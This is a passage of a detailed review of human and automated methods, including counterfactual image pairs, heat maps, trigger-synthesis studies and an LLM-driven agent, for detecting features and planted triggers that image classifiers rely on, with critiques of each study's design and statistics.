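Overall, people did not do significantly better with counterfactuals than with the grid, which needs no generator. Counterfactuals helped people find the legs and the colour, but also led more of them to think the background mattered. If we pool the attributes, people with counterfactuals had a hit rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, compared with 79% and 17% for people with the grid. That gives a d′ of about 2.0 against 1.8, and a criterion c of about −0.3 against 0.1. This is a rough calculation, because some attributes are harder to judge than others, but it suggests that counterfactuals mainly made people more willing to call an attribute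 relevant.

The generator did change the background slightly, so the participants who were wrong about it had not imagined the change. A separate network, trained to estimate a drawing's attributes, measured an average shift of 0.045 in the background, compared with 0.44 in colour and 0.66 in leg position. In their written reasons, 29 people said the background had not changed and 21 said it had. Twelve of those 21 concluded that the background was relevant, which accounts for all but one of the wrong answers. The other nine thought the change was too slight to matter.

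Many participants also expected every picture to support a hypothesis. One reasoned that colour could not matter because both kinds of animal came in blue. Most people who argued this way missed the colour bias, while others did better by asking whether one kind was blue more often. The same expectation could mislead people looking at generated pairs. If the sky changes as expected in 67% of pairs, someone who looks at 16 pairs will see about eleven examples and five apparent exceptions. If the slope of a pen changes in 9%, they will see one or two examples on average, with a 22% chance of seeing none (0.91¹⁶).

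Participants who used the concept display were right less than half of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They often saw the whole animal highlighted and could not tell whether its colour, shape or posture was responsible. Heat maps and highlights have this problem whenever two features occupy the same part of a picture, and counterfactuals avoid it by showing how that part changes.

In a first study with 43 usable responses, only 49% of people found the colour bias with the grid. *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier pilot with 30 people and a similar display, reports that 43% found the colour bias and 47% found a second planted bias, the animal's rotation. To show that generated pairs are worth the computing time, researchers should compare them with a sorted grid, because showing people nothing is too easy to beat.

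### Recognising a change is not the same as finding a reliance

People can recognise a change very well without learning what a classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, a method from Google that trains a generator using information from the classifier, then searches for individual generator settings that alter the classifier's score. One setting might add glasses to a face and another might change the eyebrows. Each set of counterfactuals therefore shows one attribute changing instead of everything at once.

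In the first user study, participants watched four short animations. The two on the left showed the same attribute changing, and participants picked which of the two on the right also showed it. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the type of picture, compared with 50% for guessing. With attributes from an older method, whose generator had no information from the classifier, they were right 65% to 91% of the time.

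People recognised the two methods' attributes almost equally well in pictures of healthy and sick leaves, at 92% and 91%. But changing the top ten StylEx attributes flipped the classifier's label for 91% of the leaf pictures, while changing ten of the older method's attributes flipped only 15%.

In the second study, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the top attribute of a classifier that judged age, everyone used the word "glasses". All the descriptions shared a word for every attribute but one, whereas with the older method they did so for fewer than half of the attributes. This shows that people can name a clean, isolated difference between two pictures and will often use the same word for it. However, nobody had injected a feature, and the participants did not have to say what the classifier relied on. Sixt and colleagues criticise similar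 tasks in earlier studies as oversimplified, because such tasks cannot measure what people have learned about the model.

### Finding a flaw that nobody had named

Zemni, Chen and colleagues (*OCTET*, 2023) used counterfactual pairs for a harder task. They trained a classifier to decide from a photograph of a road whether the car carrying the camera could turn right, and deliberately gave it a flaw so that cars on the left side of the road could also affect its answer. Twenty volunteers familiar with deep learning studied 16 photographs, each with the classifier's decision and a generated counterfactual. Another twenty saw the photographs and decisions without the counterfactuals.

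Both groups then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new photographs. Those who had seen counterfactuals were right 70% of the time, and the others 52.5%, which is barely better than guessing. Finally, everyone described in their own words how the classifier behaved, and 65% of the counterfactual group mentioned the left side, compared with nobody in the comparison group.

With twenty people per group, the 95% intervals are wide, from 43% to 82% and from 0% to 16%, but they are far apart. This is the best evidence that counterfactual pairs can lead people to an injected feature without a hint about what it is. Even so, about a third of a technically experienced group missed it. *OCTET* reasonably concludes that people may miss a flaw even when the generated pictures show it.

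Some details of the design probably raised the 65%. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs in the study, far more often than a tester would normally see, and its mistakes may have drawn attention to the flaw. The question on the form about "any problem or unexpected behavior" also suggests that there was one. The scoring counted anyone who used the word "left", for whatever reason, as having found the feature. None of this explains why the comparison group scored zero, because it saw the same photographs and questions. But that group had only 16 unsorted pictures, and it might have done better with a grid of 50 sorted by the classifier's certainty.

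Other studies have found smaller benefits or none. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews research on counterfactual explanations, mostly with tabular data rather than images, and describes the support for them as mixed. In one experiment it covers, counterfactuals made people no better at predicting test cases than no explanation did.

### Choosing from eight options

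Casper and colleagues tested nine methods of searching for a picture, or a patch to paste into one, that pushes a network towards a planted label. They did not use counterfactual pairs. For each of the twelve triggers, participants saw ten such images and chose the trigger from a list of eight options. The study had 1,000 participants, with a separate group of 100 for each method and another 100 who saw images from all nine methods together.

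Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Participants were right 47% of the time with the best single method, 12% with the worst two, and 49% with all nine together, which is not significantly better than the best method alone. Accuracy with the best method varied widely by type of trigger: 80% for ordinary objects such as a fork, 50% for pasted-in patches, and 12% for styles, which are textures such as wood grain applied to the whole picture.

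The network's reliance on a trigger was a poor predictor of how easily people found it. Styles changed the label in 82% to 100% of pictures, yet people identified them no better than chance. Objects changed it in only 31% to 43%, and people usually recognised them. The answer format may have contributed, because people chose among words for objects and among pictures for patches and styles. But a method that synthesises recognisable things will do better with an object such as a fork than with a texture, however much the network depends on the texture.

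Some images misled people. With the best method, only 1 person in 100 chose the jaguar pattern, compared with about 12 in 100 expected from guessing. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text and could in principle replace the participants, did worse overall than they did.

The following year, a competition invited other researchers to beat these results (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). One team set a new record on the multiple-choice test, though style triggers remained hard to find. The teams also tried to name four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) without a list of options, using any method they liked.

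Five teams made 20 guesses and got 15 right. Two teams named all four features. How much the classifier relied on a feature was again a poor predictor of how many teams found it. Four teams found the chair, which changed the label in 18% of pictures, while three found the potted plant, which changed it in 40%.

Both teams with perfect scores compared the faulty network with an ordinary one. One listed concepts that affected only the faulty network, and the other looked for differences in how the two networks distributed their predictions. Two successes don't prove that the comparison is why they won, but it is an obvious way to separate a planted association from the thousands that any network learns. These teams were specialists who had full access to the network and knew that the triggers existed, so we can't infer much from their success about what a casual viewer would find.

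Planted triggers may also be unusually easy to find. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trigger tends to create a strong association, and that real debugging may be much harder. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) gives some support for this. It tested heat maps that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier. Participants studied examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted new ones. Three kinds of heat map significantly improved their predictions for a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, but no kind tested helped them understand an ImageNet classifier's mistakes.

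### Confirming, choosing and naming

Sixt and colleagues asked participants to confirm or reject features that someone else had named. Casper and colleagues asked participants to choose a feature from a list, and Zemni and colleagues asked them to name one themselves. These tasks get harder in that order, and their raw scores are not comparable because the chance of guessing correctly differs between them.

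A simple correction helps. If a share k of people know the answer and the rest pick at random from m options, the share who answer correctly is

p = k + (1 − k)/m,

and therefore

k = (p − 1/m) ÷ (1 − 1/m).

| Experiment | Task | Right by guessing | Right in the experiment | Estimated share who knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues, colour, grid | Confirm | 50% | 59% | 18% |
| Sixt and colleagues, colour, counterfactuals | Confirm | 50% | 82% | 65% |
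| Casper and colleagues, best single method | Choose from eight | 12.5% | 47% | 39% |
| Zemni and colleagues, counterfactuals | Name | near 0% | 65% | 65% |

The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly, which isn't always true. For the jaguar pattern, it gives an impossible −13%. It also doesn't account for differences in difficulty between the flaws, so we can't conclude from the table that naming a flaw is as easy as confirming one. The table still shows that 59% on a yes-or-no question can mean that hardly anyone knew the answer.

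People who can correctly confirm that a classifier relies on a feature when asked about it might not be able to name that feature unprompted. Without a question that points to the sky, they have to notice the clouds among all the other changes, suspect that the clouds matter more than the greener lawn, and see that the same change occurs in other pairs.

Suspecting a fault is also easier than describing it. *GLOBE-CE* (2023) reports a small experiment with tables of data instead of images. Its participants, who had a background in AI, read rules describing what people would have to change about themselves to get a better decision from a model, then said whether the rules were biased and why. When an older method produced the rules, seven out of eight people said there was a bias, which would have given the method a score of 88% if only the yes-or-no answers had counted. None of them described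 the bias correctly, because the method had shown them a bias in the model's decisions but misled them about the changes the model required.

Testers who want to know whether a method can discover unknown faults should therefore rely on the open descriptions, which the castle-and-palace rating sheet collects before the direct questions. They should score these descriptions against a rule written beforehand. For the castles, the rule should accept "the sky affects the answer" and probably "the weather", but not "the background looks odd". Comparing the descriptions with the later answers shows how much the direct questions help.

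### What a warning does, and why some people should see a sound classifier

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal and others did not. To measure the effect of a warning, the researchers told one group explicitly about possible misleading signals and told the other group nothing.

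They did not use counterfactual pairs either. SmoothGrad produces a heat map of influential pixels, TCAV measures how strongly a classifier responds to a concept the tester supplies, and influence functions list the training pictures that most affected a decision. A comparison group saw only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
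|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty classifier, and only with a warning. This fits the difference between confirming a feature and naming one, because TCAV can measure reliance on the planted signal only if someone has already thought to test for it.

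The warning also lowered the median rating of the *sound* classifier from 4 to 3, both for people who used TCAV and for people who saw only predictions. Some of the drop from 3 to 2 for faulty classifiers with TCAV could therefore be general suspicion, though all of it would have looked like better detection if the study had included only faulty classifiers. Comparing with a sound classifier is the right approach, but the exact differences shouldn't carry much weight, because medians on a five-point scale can jump by a full point when a few people change their minds.

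Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations are ineffective when people don't know the signal in advance, which is a little stronger than the ratings support. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty classifier a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated them the same. Those who saw the explanations may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what. The question about deployment also measures detection only indirectly, because people may find a bias and decide it doesn't matter. Sixt and colleagues chose a different question because participants in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

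An explanation can itself wrongly suggest that a classifier relies on a feature. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a conspicuous tag into dog pictures and ran four heat-map methods on a classifier that ignored the tag. They then measured how similar the maps were to one that highlighted only the tag. On their scale, two unrelated pictures score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 counts as high. The four methods scored between 0.73 and 0.81. A person looking at such a map would reasonably conclude that the classifier relied on the tag.

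The main weakness of the driving experiment is that it didn't include a classifier that ignored cars on the left. We therefore don't know how many people would have blamed those cars after seeing counterfactuals for such a classifier. Some might have if the generator moves cars around in every picture. People asked to describe a problem will often supply one, and several in the comparison group wrote about yellow lines or other road markings.

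Including irrelevant attributes in the questions, as Sixt and colleagues did, takes less work. It shows whether participants call everything relevant, but not whether they would have called colour relevant for a classifier that didn't use it. The better design gives half of the participants the control classifier and doesn't tell anyone which one they have. In a naming task, the useful result is then the difference between the share of people who blame the sky when shown the faulty classifier and the share who blame it when shown the control.

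### Whether experts would do better

Most participants in these experiments were not experts in the subject of the pictures. The cartoon-animal experiments used non-experts deliberately, because nobody has prior knowledge of the animals and anyone can learn to tell them apart in a few minutes. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does badly on their drawings would probably also do badly on natural pictures with overlapping features. That seems reasonable, but a method that does well on the drawings could still do badly on photographs, which contain many more things that can change.

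Adebayo and colleagues' 200 participants included 51 machine-learning researchers and practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the field. The published medians pool all the participants, so we can't tell from them whether experience with machine learning helped. We can't tell from the driving experiment either, because it recruited only people who knew deep learning.

Medical evidence is similarly limited. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. The study described there as the most rigorous compared generated counterfactuals with two kinds of heat map among 118 people. Counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not clinicians. In another of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans.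 Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the second increase was not significant.

Experts do not always act on a visible fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study in which some doctors diagnosing hospital patients received advice from deliberately biased models. The models' explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The biased advice made the doctors' diagnoses much less accurate, and the explanations did not help the doctors regain accuracy.

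These doctors were trying to diagnose a patient, and they might have noticed more if their only task had been to inspect a classifier. The dermatologists who compared generated skin pictures were inspecting one, but nobody knew all the features they should have found. To measure how often experts find an injected feature, researchers would need to plant one in a medical classifier, such as a ruler beside every melanoma, and show specialists counterfactual pairs from both that classifier and a control. The specialists might focus on the mole and miss the ruler, or they might notice it but dismiss it as irrelevant to the diagnosis, even though that irrelevance is why the classifier's reliance on it would matter.

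## Checking that the flagged change is what moved the classifier

Even when a specialist correctly spots a ruler beside the melanomas, or a rater correctly flags a cloudier sky, the ruler or the clouds may not be what changed the classifier's answer, because something else in the pictures may have changed too.

Thick cloud, for example, darkens the upper half of a picture. A classifier that learned to detect a dark upper half will respond to clouds, but also to dusk and tall trees. A rater asked which sky is cloudier will flag its pairs correctly every time. Anyone who concludes from this that the classifier uses clouds will wrongly expect it to recognize a palace on a clear evening.

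Ordinary test photographs can't show which of two features a classifier relies on if the features usually occur together. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, by Weng, Pegios and colleagues, discusses classifiers that may recognise heart disease from a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to have text markers, a drop in accuracy on X-rays without pacemakers could be due to the missing pacemakers or to missing text markers.

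One description can cover several changes. The dermatologists in DeGrave and colleagues' study often noted darker background skin in the malignant version of a clinical photograph. In some pairs the darkening formed a rim around the mole, which in effect made the mole larger. In others it deepened a shadow or spread over all the skin. The classifier might be responding to the size of the mole, the lighting or the skin tone, and the dermatologists would record "darker background" in each case.

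The change that moved the classifier can also be too faint for raters to see. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a visually subtle change may have a large effect on a prediction. More raters or better instructions wouldn't help in that case, because the raters already judge the visible changes correctly.

The opposite error occurs when the classifier relies on a feature that the generator can't change. If the search then changes the label some other way, the raters may report a weak reliance and miss a strong one. Cohen and colleagues' generator, which was trained on a very broad collection of photographs, struggled to alter the features of birds.

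### Changing one feature and nothing else

The direct check is to choose a feature, change only that feature in many pictures, and measure the average change in the classifier's score,

effect = average of f(x′) − f(x),

where x is a picture, x′ is the same picture with the feature changed, and f is the score for one label. If the classifier ignores the feature, the average should be close to zero.

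A counterfactual search follows the classifier's responses, so it tends to find the classifier's quirks. The direct check isolates the feature, and it also reduces this risk because the tester chooses the change without using those responses. The new clouds are therefore unlikely to contain a hidden pattern that pushes that particular network toward "castle".

A tester can do a rough version of this check with existing pairs by cutting the sky out of each picture and pasting it into the other. These invented "castle" scores show how the result might look for one pair.

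| | Original sky | Altered sky |
|---|---|---|
| Original building and grounds | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Altered building and grounds | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The score rose by 0.55 between the original and the altered picture. The new sky adds only 0.10, whichever building is under it, and changes to the rest of the picture add the other 0.45. A rater would still be right to flag the pair.

Swapping skies has two weaknesses. First, the cut may leave a visible seam that affects the score. To check for this, the tester can paste in an unrelated clear sky and see whether the score still changes. Second, any hidden pattern in the altered sky will be copied along with it. Pasting in a cloudy sky from an unrelated photograph helps here. If those clouds raise the score as much as the generated ones did, a hidden pattern isn't needed to explain the increase.

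DeGrave and colleagues ran the direct check for one feature that their dermatologists had reported, pinker skin. They shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images by changing the two tint coordinates in CIELUV, a standard system for describing colours. They recorded how the scores of all five classifiers changed over a range of shifts.

DeepDerm and Scanoma responded in opposite directions, as the dermatologists' answers had suggested. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also marked the average colour difference in the pairs that the dermatologists had called pinker, so readers can see how a shift of that size affects the scores.

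The check also shows again that how often a change is noted is a poor measure of how strongly it affects a classifier. The dermatologists had noted pinker skin most often for SIIM-ISIC, but DeepDerm's score changed most when the colour was shifted.

The shift tinted the whole photograph, including the mole, so it confirms that the classifiers respond to colour balance, but not that pinker skin around an unchanged mole would have the same effect. But in many of the pairs, the pinkness also covered the picture evenly. Cameras make similar adjustments when they correct the white balance, so a different camera setting could change a diagnosis.

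Colour was easy to test because a formula can change it. An atypical pigment network, which is an irregular mesh of brown lines within a mole, is harder. To remove it, an editor has to invent the skin between and beneath the lines without changing the mole's colour or outline. In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues judged that existing techniques could not reliably change most of the features they had found without changing others. For those features, the evidence that the classifier relies on them still comes from the generated pairs, together with the steps the team took to stop the generator from making irrelevant changes.

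### Editing photographs and checking the edit

Later tools can isolate more kinds of feature. Weng and colleagues use a diffusion model, steered by a network that recognises pacemakers, to remove a pacemaker from an X-ray. At each step, a program compares the current picture with the original, marks the regions that differ most, and restores the original everywhere else. This keeps the edit small without anyone outlining the pacemaker. The method took 46 minutes to alter 1,000 pictures of faces, while the method it builds on took just over 12 hours.

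They tested it on classifiers with known differences in training. For each of four tasks, they trained one classifier on data in which every positive case had the irrelevant feature and no negative case did, one on data with a 75–25 split, and one on balanced data. They then added or removed the feature in new pictures. The table gives the average absolute change in the classifier's score.

| Task | Feature changed | Complete link in training | 75–25 split | No link |
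|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The numbers fall as the link weakens, as they should, but not to zero. Editing pacemakers still moved the balanced classifier's score by 0.12 on average. Removing a pacemaker lowered the score for an enlarged heart by an average of 0.40 when the link had been complete, but raised it by 0.01 when there had been no link. The edits evidently move the balanced classifier's score in both directions, and these changes nearly cancel when averaged with their signs. A signed average is therefore a better measure of reliance, but the tester still needs to make the same edits for a control classifier.

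The chest drain results show that a tester who only removes a feature can miss a classifier's reliance on it. The classifier trained on the complete link clearly depended on drains. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.98 on data with the same link and only 0.65 on balanced data. Adding a drain raised its score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Weng and colleagues don't explain the difference. The editor may leave traces of a thin tube, or the classifier may have been responding to something else that accompanies a drain.

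Image editors also make changes that nobody requested. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (Hinns and Martens, 2024) describes an image generator that replaced the water around a boat with grass, but also altered the passengers' faces and wrote text across the grass. Hinns and Martens found such damage difficult to detect automatically, and less severe when the region was small and the generator had no text prompt. In the face examples that Weng and colleagues show, every method they tried changed more than the smile. They also warn that an editor may alter the disease along with the pacemaker if the two occurred together in its training data. They tried to prevent this by training the steering network only on patients with the disease.

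With newer editors, a tester can describe the change in words, though the wording can need some care. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tell their software to ask for a replacement rather than use wording such as "remove the clouds". *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs* (2026) uses an editing model to change chosen details in photographs. A tester can reasonably try "replace the cloudy sky with a clear blue sky" on a photograph of a castle, but should check the result before relying on it.

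Subtracting one picture from the other is useful when the edit should affect only one region, though it is of little use for most generated pairs. An edit to the sky should leave the building and the lawn exactly as they were, so any difference there is an error. When a change can't be confined to one region, other networks can be used to detect side effects. In their face experiments, Weng and colleagues used a network that recognises 40 attributes and found that altering a smile with their methods changed about three of them on average. Some of these changes, such as an open mouth, may be part of the smile, but others may not.

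The tester should also make sham edits, such as replacing one clear sky with another. If these change the score as much as adding clouds does, the editing itself is causing the change. Someone who doesn't know which edits are shams should check that clouds appear only in the real ones.

Real photographs provide a further check. After finding that certain settings and poses seemed to affect two widely used vision models, Li and colleagues collected real photographs with and without each feature. The scores all differed in the same direction as in the generated pictures, but by different amounts. In generated pictures, CLIP's average score for "teacher" was 0.22 in classrooms and 0.17 elsewhere. In real photographs, the averages were 0.25 and 0.23. For YOLOv8, which detects objects for self-driving cars, the score for pedestrians fell from 0.54 with a crosswalk to 0.33 without one in generated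 pictures, and from 0.49 to 0.07 in real ones. Real photographs avoid the generator's biases but bring back the problem of correlated features. For example, a street without a crosswalk may also be darker or have its pedestrians further away.

### Replacing the human rater

Cohen and colleagues use other classifiers to rate the pairs. As with the smiles and eyebrows, they divide the change in a second classifier's score by the change in the score of the classifier under test, and call the result the relative change. A value of 1 means that both scores changed equally, 0 means that the second score didn't change, and a negative value means that the scores changed in opposite directions. A program can calculate this for thousands of pairs.

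The test covered three classifiers that distinguish waterbirds from land birds, with a classifier for watery backgrounds as the rater. The relative change was 0.35 for an ordinary classifier, 0.25 for one trained with Group DRO, a method that gives extra weight to whichever group of pictures the network handles worst, and 0.42 for one trained with another corrective method. On bird pictures that broke the usual link with the background, their areas under the curve were 0.69, 0.92 and 0.65 respectively, so the classifiers that seemed to rely more on the background also did worse when that link was broken. However, three classifiers is a small sample, and none was known to ignore the background, so we can't tell how far 0.25 is above the value such a classifier would have.

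An automatic rater can rely on shortcuts too. Cohen and colleagues imagine a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both give low scores to beaches. If the search adds a beach to a farm scene, both scores fall, and the drop in the chicken score makes it look as if something chicken-like changed. They also imagine a beach classifier that actually detects the absence of cows. Its score would stay the same if a beach appeared behind the same cow. They recommend using several classifiers for the same feature, trained on different datasets, and having experts look at the pictures.

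Another reason to choose unrelated classifiers is that the face classifiers in the experiments are identical except for their last layer. A hidden pattern that alters the output of the shared layers could therefore change both the "smiling" and "arched eyebrows" scores, even if neither the mouth nor the eyebrows visibly changed. Human raters don't have this weakness, and a separately trained network should have less of it.

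Hinns and Martens alter one region of a picture at a time, which avoids having to judge differences. A model first divides each picture into named regions, such as "rock" or "tree". A program then blurs, recolours or repaints each region in turn, records whether the classifier's label changes, and tabulates which names account for the most changes. For a classifier that had learned to recognise climbing from pictures taken on rock faces, blurring the rock accounted for 46.2% of all label changes, and the next region, trees, for 11.7%. The classifier's accuracy was 99% on its training pictures and only 21% on pictures with different backgrounds.

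The choice of denominator can hide a fault in these tables. In another experiment, Hinns and Martens put watermarks on 10% of the horse pictures used to train a classifier for horses and zebras. Erasing a watermark changed the label in only 1.2% of all training pictures, the lowest rate among seven kinds of region. But few pictures had a watermark, and where the software found one, erasing it changed the label 24.5% of the time, the highest rate of the seven. Banners (23.8%) and rocks (21.7%) were close behind, so someone who didn't know that watermarks had been planted would have had little reason to single them out.

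These tables still depend on human choices. The general-purpose segmentation model that Hinns and Martens used has 133 labels, but "watermark" isn't one of them, so they had to prompt a second model with the word. The type of edit also matters, since blurring barely changes still water but greatly changes fur. Region names also describe some faults poorly. A table could show that the sky matters without showing whether cloud or colour is responsible, and it has no row for the direction a pen slopes.

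Another approach is to sort heat maps into groups automatically, hoping that each group represents one way of reaching an answer. Delzer and Bender tried this with a method called SpRAy and found it dependable only for simple drawings of squares. On faces with a planted link between hair colour and gender, it sorted the pictures by background colour instead. On microscope images from two hospitals, it picked out a black bar that happened to appear in some of the pictures. Fully automatic grouping almost never produced usable labels, and they got better results by drawing the groups by hand on plots of the data.

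Vision-language models, which take pictures and answer in words, can in principle answer the same open question as a person, "What differs between these two pictures?" Li and colleagues use one, GPT-4o, to describe pictures and to summarise what several have in common. It works without seeing the list of suspected features, as a human rater should. They don't compare its descriptions with people's, so we can't tell from their results how often it would miss a thin cloud or report one that isn't there.

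A tester can measure how well a model judges image pairs by giving it the same known-answer pairs that human raters judge. Small changes are the most important to test, because a model that notices a thunderstorm may still miss a few wisps of cloud. Showing each pair in both orders reveals whether the model favours one side. Until a model passes such a test, it is better suited to suggesting features for people to check than to producing a flag rate on its own.

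### An agent that tests its own explanations

Li and colleagues automate the whole investigation. They built 130 object detectors that rely on 18 kinds of known features, including the colour or material of an object, its surroundings, and the age or gender of the person with it. For example, one detector responds best to red buses, and another to birds on beaches.

They didn't train these reliances into a network. Each detector combines an ordinary object detector, which gives a score O(x), with a second model that checks for the required feature. If the object is missing, the result is a low random score. Otherwise the result is

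O(x) if the feature is present, and (1 − α) × O(x) if it is absent.

α sets how strongly the classifier relies on the feature. The paper describes α inconsistently, and in one place multiplies the score by α itself, but in its results, 0.9 is a strong reliance and 0.5 a weak one, which fits the formula above. If a red bus scores 0.80, an otherwise identical blue bus scores 0.08 when α is 0.9 and 0.40 when α is 0.5.

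Assembling the classifier from detectors avoids a doubt that arises when a fault is trained into a network, which is whether the network learned something else. The second model can still make mistakes, such as taking an orange bus for a red one. The classifier's reliance is also simpler than usual, because each feature is either present or absent, whereas a trained network may respond gradually to many features at once.

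The investigator is an agent, a program in which a language model (here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024) chooses each step. It can look up the real photographs that score highest, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and run the detector on them. It proposes several explanations, writes code to test them, and revises them until it reaches a conclusion such as "the detector prefers teddy bears in educational settings".

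The agent then has to test that conclusion on new pictures. A separate language model describes twenty pictures of the object: ten with the feature, which should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten without it, which should score low. An image generator makes the pictures and the detector scores them. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, the agent studies the failures and starts again. With the teddy bears, it found that the highest scores came from pictures of children playing with the bear, whether or not they were in a classroom. The agent usually stopped after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

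Li and colleagues grade an explanation by its predictiveness,

predictiveness = number of pictures whose score was high or low as predicted ÷ number of pictures.

The researchers compared the agent with three alternatives. The first described the highest-scoring photographs without running experiments. The second was a similar agent that didn't test its conclusion. The third ran that simpler agent ten times and kept the most predictive answer. The full agent's explanations became more predictive over successive rounds, overtook all three alternatives, and approached the score of a correct description written by the researchers.

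The agent has an advantage on this measure because it revises its answers using almost the same test. A separate comparison avoids that problem by having GPT-4 read the correct description and two candidates, then choose the candidate closer in meaning. For strong reliances, GPT-4 chose the full agent's answer over each alternative about 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. This is a modest improvement, and the chosen answer could still be wrong.

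When the classifier relied on a feature only weakly, the agent scored lower and took more rounds. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because even a correct description predicts less well when the feature has less effect. At α = 0.5, for example, the classifier can score a clear picture of a blue bus higher than a poor picture of a red one. The agent's score should therefore be compared with the correct description's score at the same strength, and it came close at both strengths.

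Li and colleagues tested unusual reliances by reversing familiar associations, making, for example, a tie detector that responds more strongly to women and an apron detector that responds more strongly to men. The agent's explanations were less predictive for these detectors than for the familiar versions, but they still improved with each round. The researchers suggest that the language model's biases limit which explanations it produces. The image generator was also biased, and almost always drew a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie.

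They tested how such a bias affects the agent's study of a detector that responds more strongly to ties on men, by varying how often the generator drew men. The agent found the reliance at every setting, but needed more rounds when the generator drew men more often. This makes sense, because a generator that draws only men gives the agent nothing to compare them with. In another test, they made the generator return unrelated images for half of the requests. The agent detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials, and sometimes switched to editing real photographs instead.

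Reliance on two features was harder to identify. Five detectors responded only when two features appeared together, such as a wooden bench on a beach. The agent identified both features for four of these detectors, while the simpler agent never identified both. Another five detectors responded to either of two features, and the agent found both features for one of them and neither for three. With only five detectors in each group, these rates are very rough, but the two kinds of combination do pose different problems for any tester.

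| Bench in the picture | Detector that needs both features | Detector that needs either feature |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden, on a beach | High | High |
| Wooden, in a city | Low | High |
| Metal, on a beach | Low | High |
| Metal, in a city | Low | Low |

If either wood or a beach is enough, changing wood to metal in a beach picture has no effect, and a tester who used only beach pictures would wrongly conclude that the material doesn't matter. If both are necessary, changing metal to wood in a city picture has no effect. The direct check should therefore use varied starting pictures, and a finding of no effect is reliable only for pictures like those tested.

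### What a predictiveness score adds to a flag rate

A predictiveness score measures how often the classifier's output follows the feature, while a flag rate measures how often the feature changed when the label did. For the castles, a tester could generate ten palaces under cloudy skies and ten under clear ones. If the classifier calls nine of the cloudy ones castles and eight of the clear ones palaces, its output matches the prediction in 17 of 20 cases, or 85%. With so few pictures, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 95%, so a tester with only one classifier should use more pictures.

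The two measures can give very different results. If the generator adds clouds whenever the search pushes towards "castle", raters may flag most pairs even for a classifier that ignores the sky. Its predictiveness score would be only about 50%, because it would give the same answers for cloudy and clear palaces. A classifier that depends on the slope of a pen may produce few flags because the search can't turn the pen. The generator may still be able to draw new pens at either slope, and the tester can always photograph some. Measuring predictiveness on these images would be a good way to find out whether the low flag rate for pens in Dunn and colleagues' experiment came from the generator or from the classifier never having learned the fault.

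A high score doesn't prove that the named feature is the cause. A request for a palace under a cloudy sky may also produce darker walls and wet paving, and the classifier could be using those. Only an edit that changes the sky but leaves the walls and paving alone can separate their effects. The classroom and the playing child are two explanations that overlap in the same way.

A high score also doesn't show that an explanation is complete. Suppose a detector accepts benches that are either wooden or on a beach, but the tester has only found out about the wood. If all the pictures show parks and streets, wooden benches will score high and metal ones low, as predicted, and the explanation will get a perfect score. Li and colleagues think their agent probably missed second features for a similar reason, since it stopped once it had found one.

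### Repairing the classifier as a test

If altered pictures show what a classifier relies on, retraining it on them should reduce that reliance. Delzer and Bender's April 2026 reproducibility study, which compares five ways of repairing biased classifiers, provides evidence of this kind. One of the five, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds an altered picture to the training set whenever a teacher judges that only an irrelevant feature has changed.

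The conditions were deliberately difficult, with most of the classifiers learning from 800 pictures that included only eight examples of each rare combination, such as blond men. Across nine datasets, the counterfactual method had the highest average accuracy over all combinations on six and the second highest on two. On one set of faces, in which nearly all the blond people were women, it raised this accuracy from 76.2% to 87.2%, while no other method got above 78.6%. It was also the only one of the five methods that needed neither labels for the misleading feature nor a few examples marked by group.

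This supports the view that the altered pictures captured something the classifiers used. But the study measures how well classifiers can be repaired, not how well someone can judge them by inspecting the pictures, and it again used a second network as the teacher. Bender also helped invent the winning method, so the study is less independent than its title might suggest.

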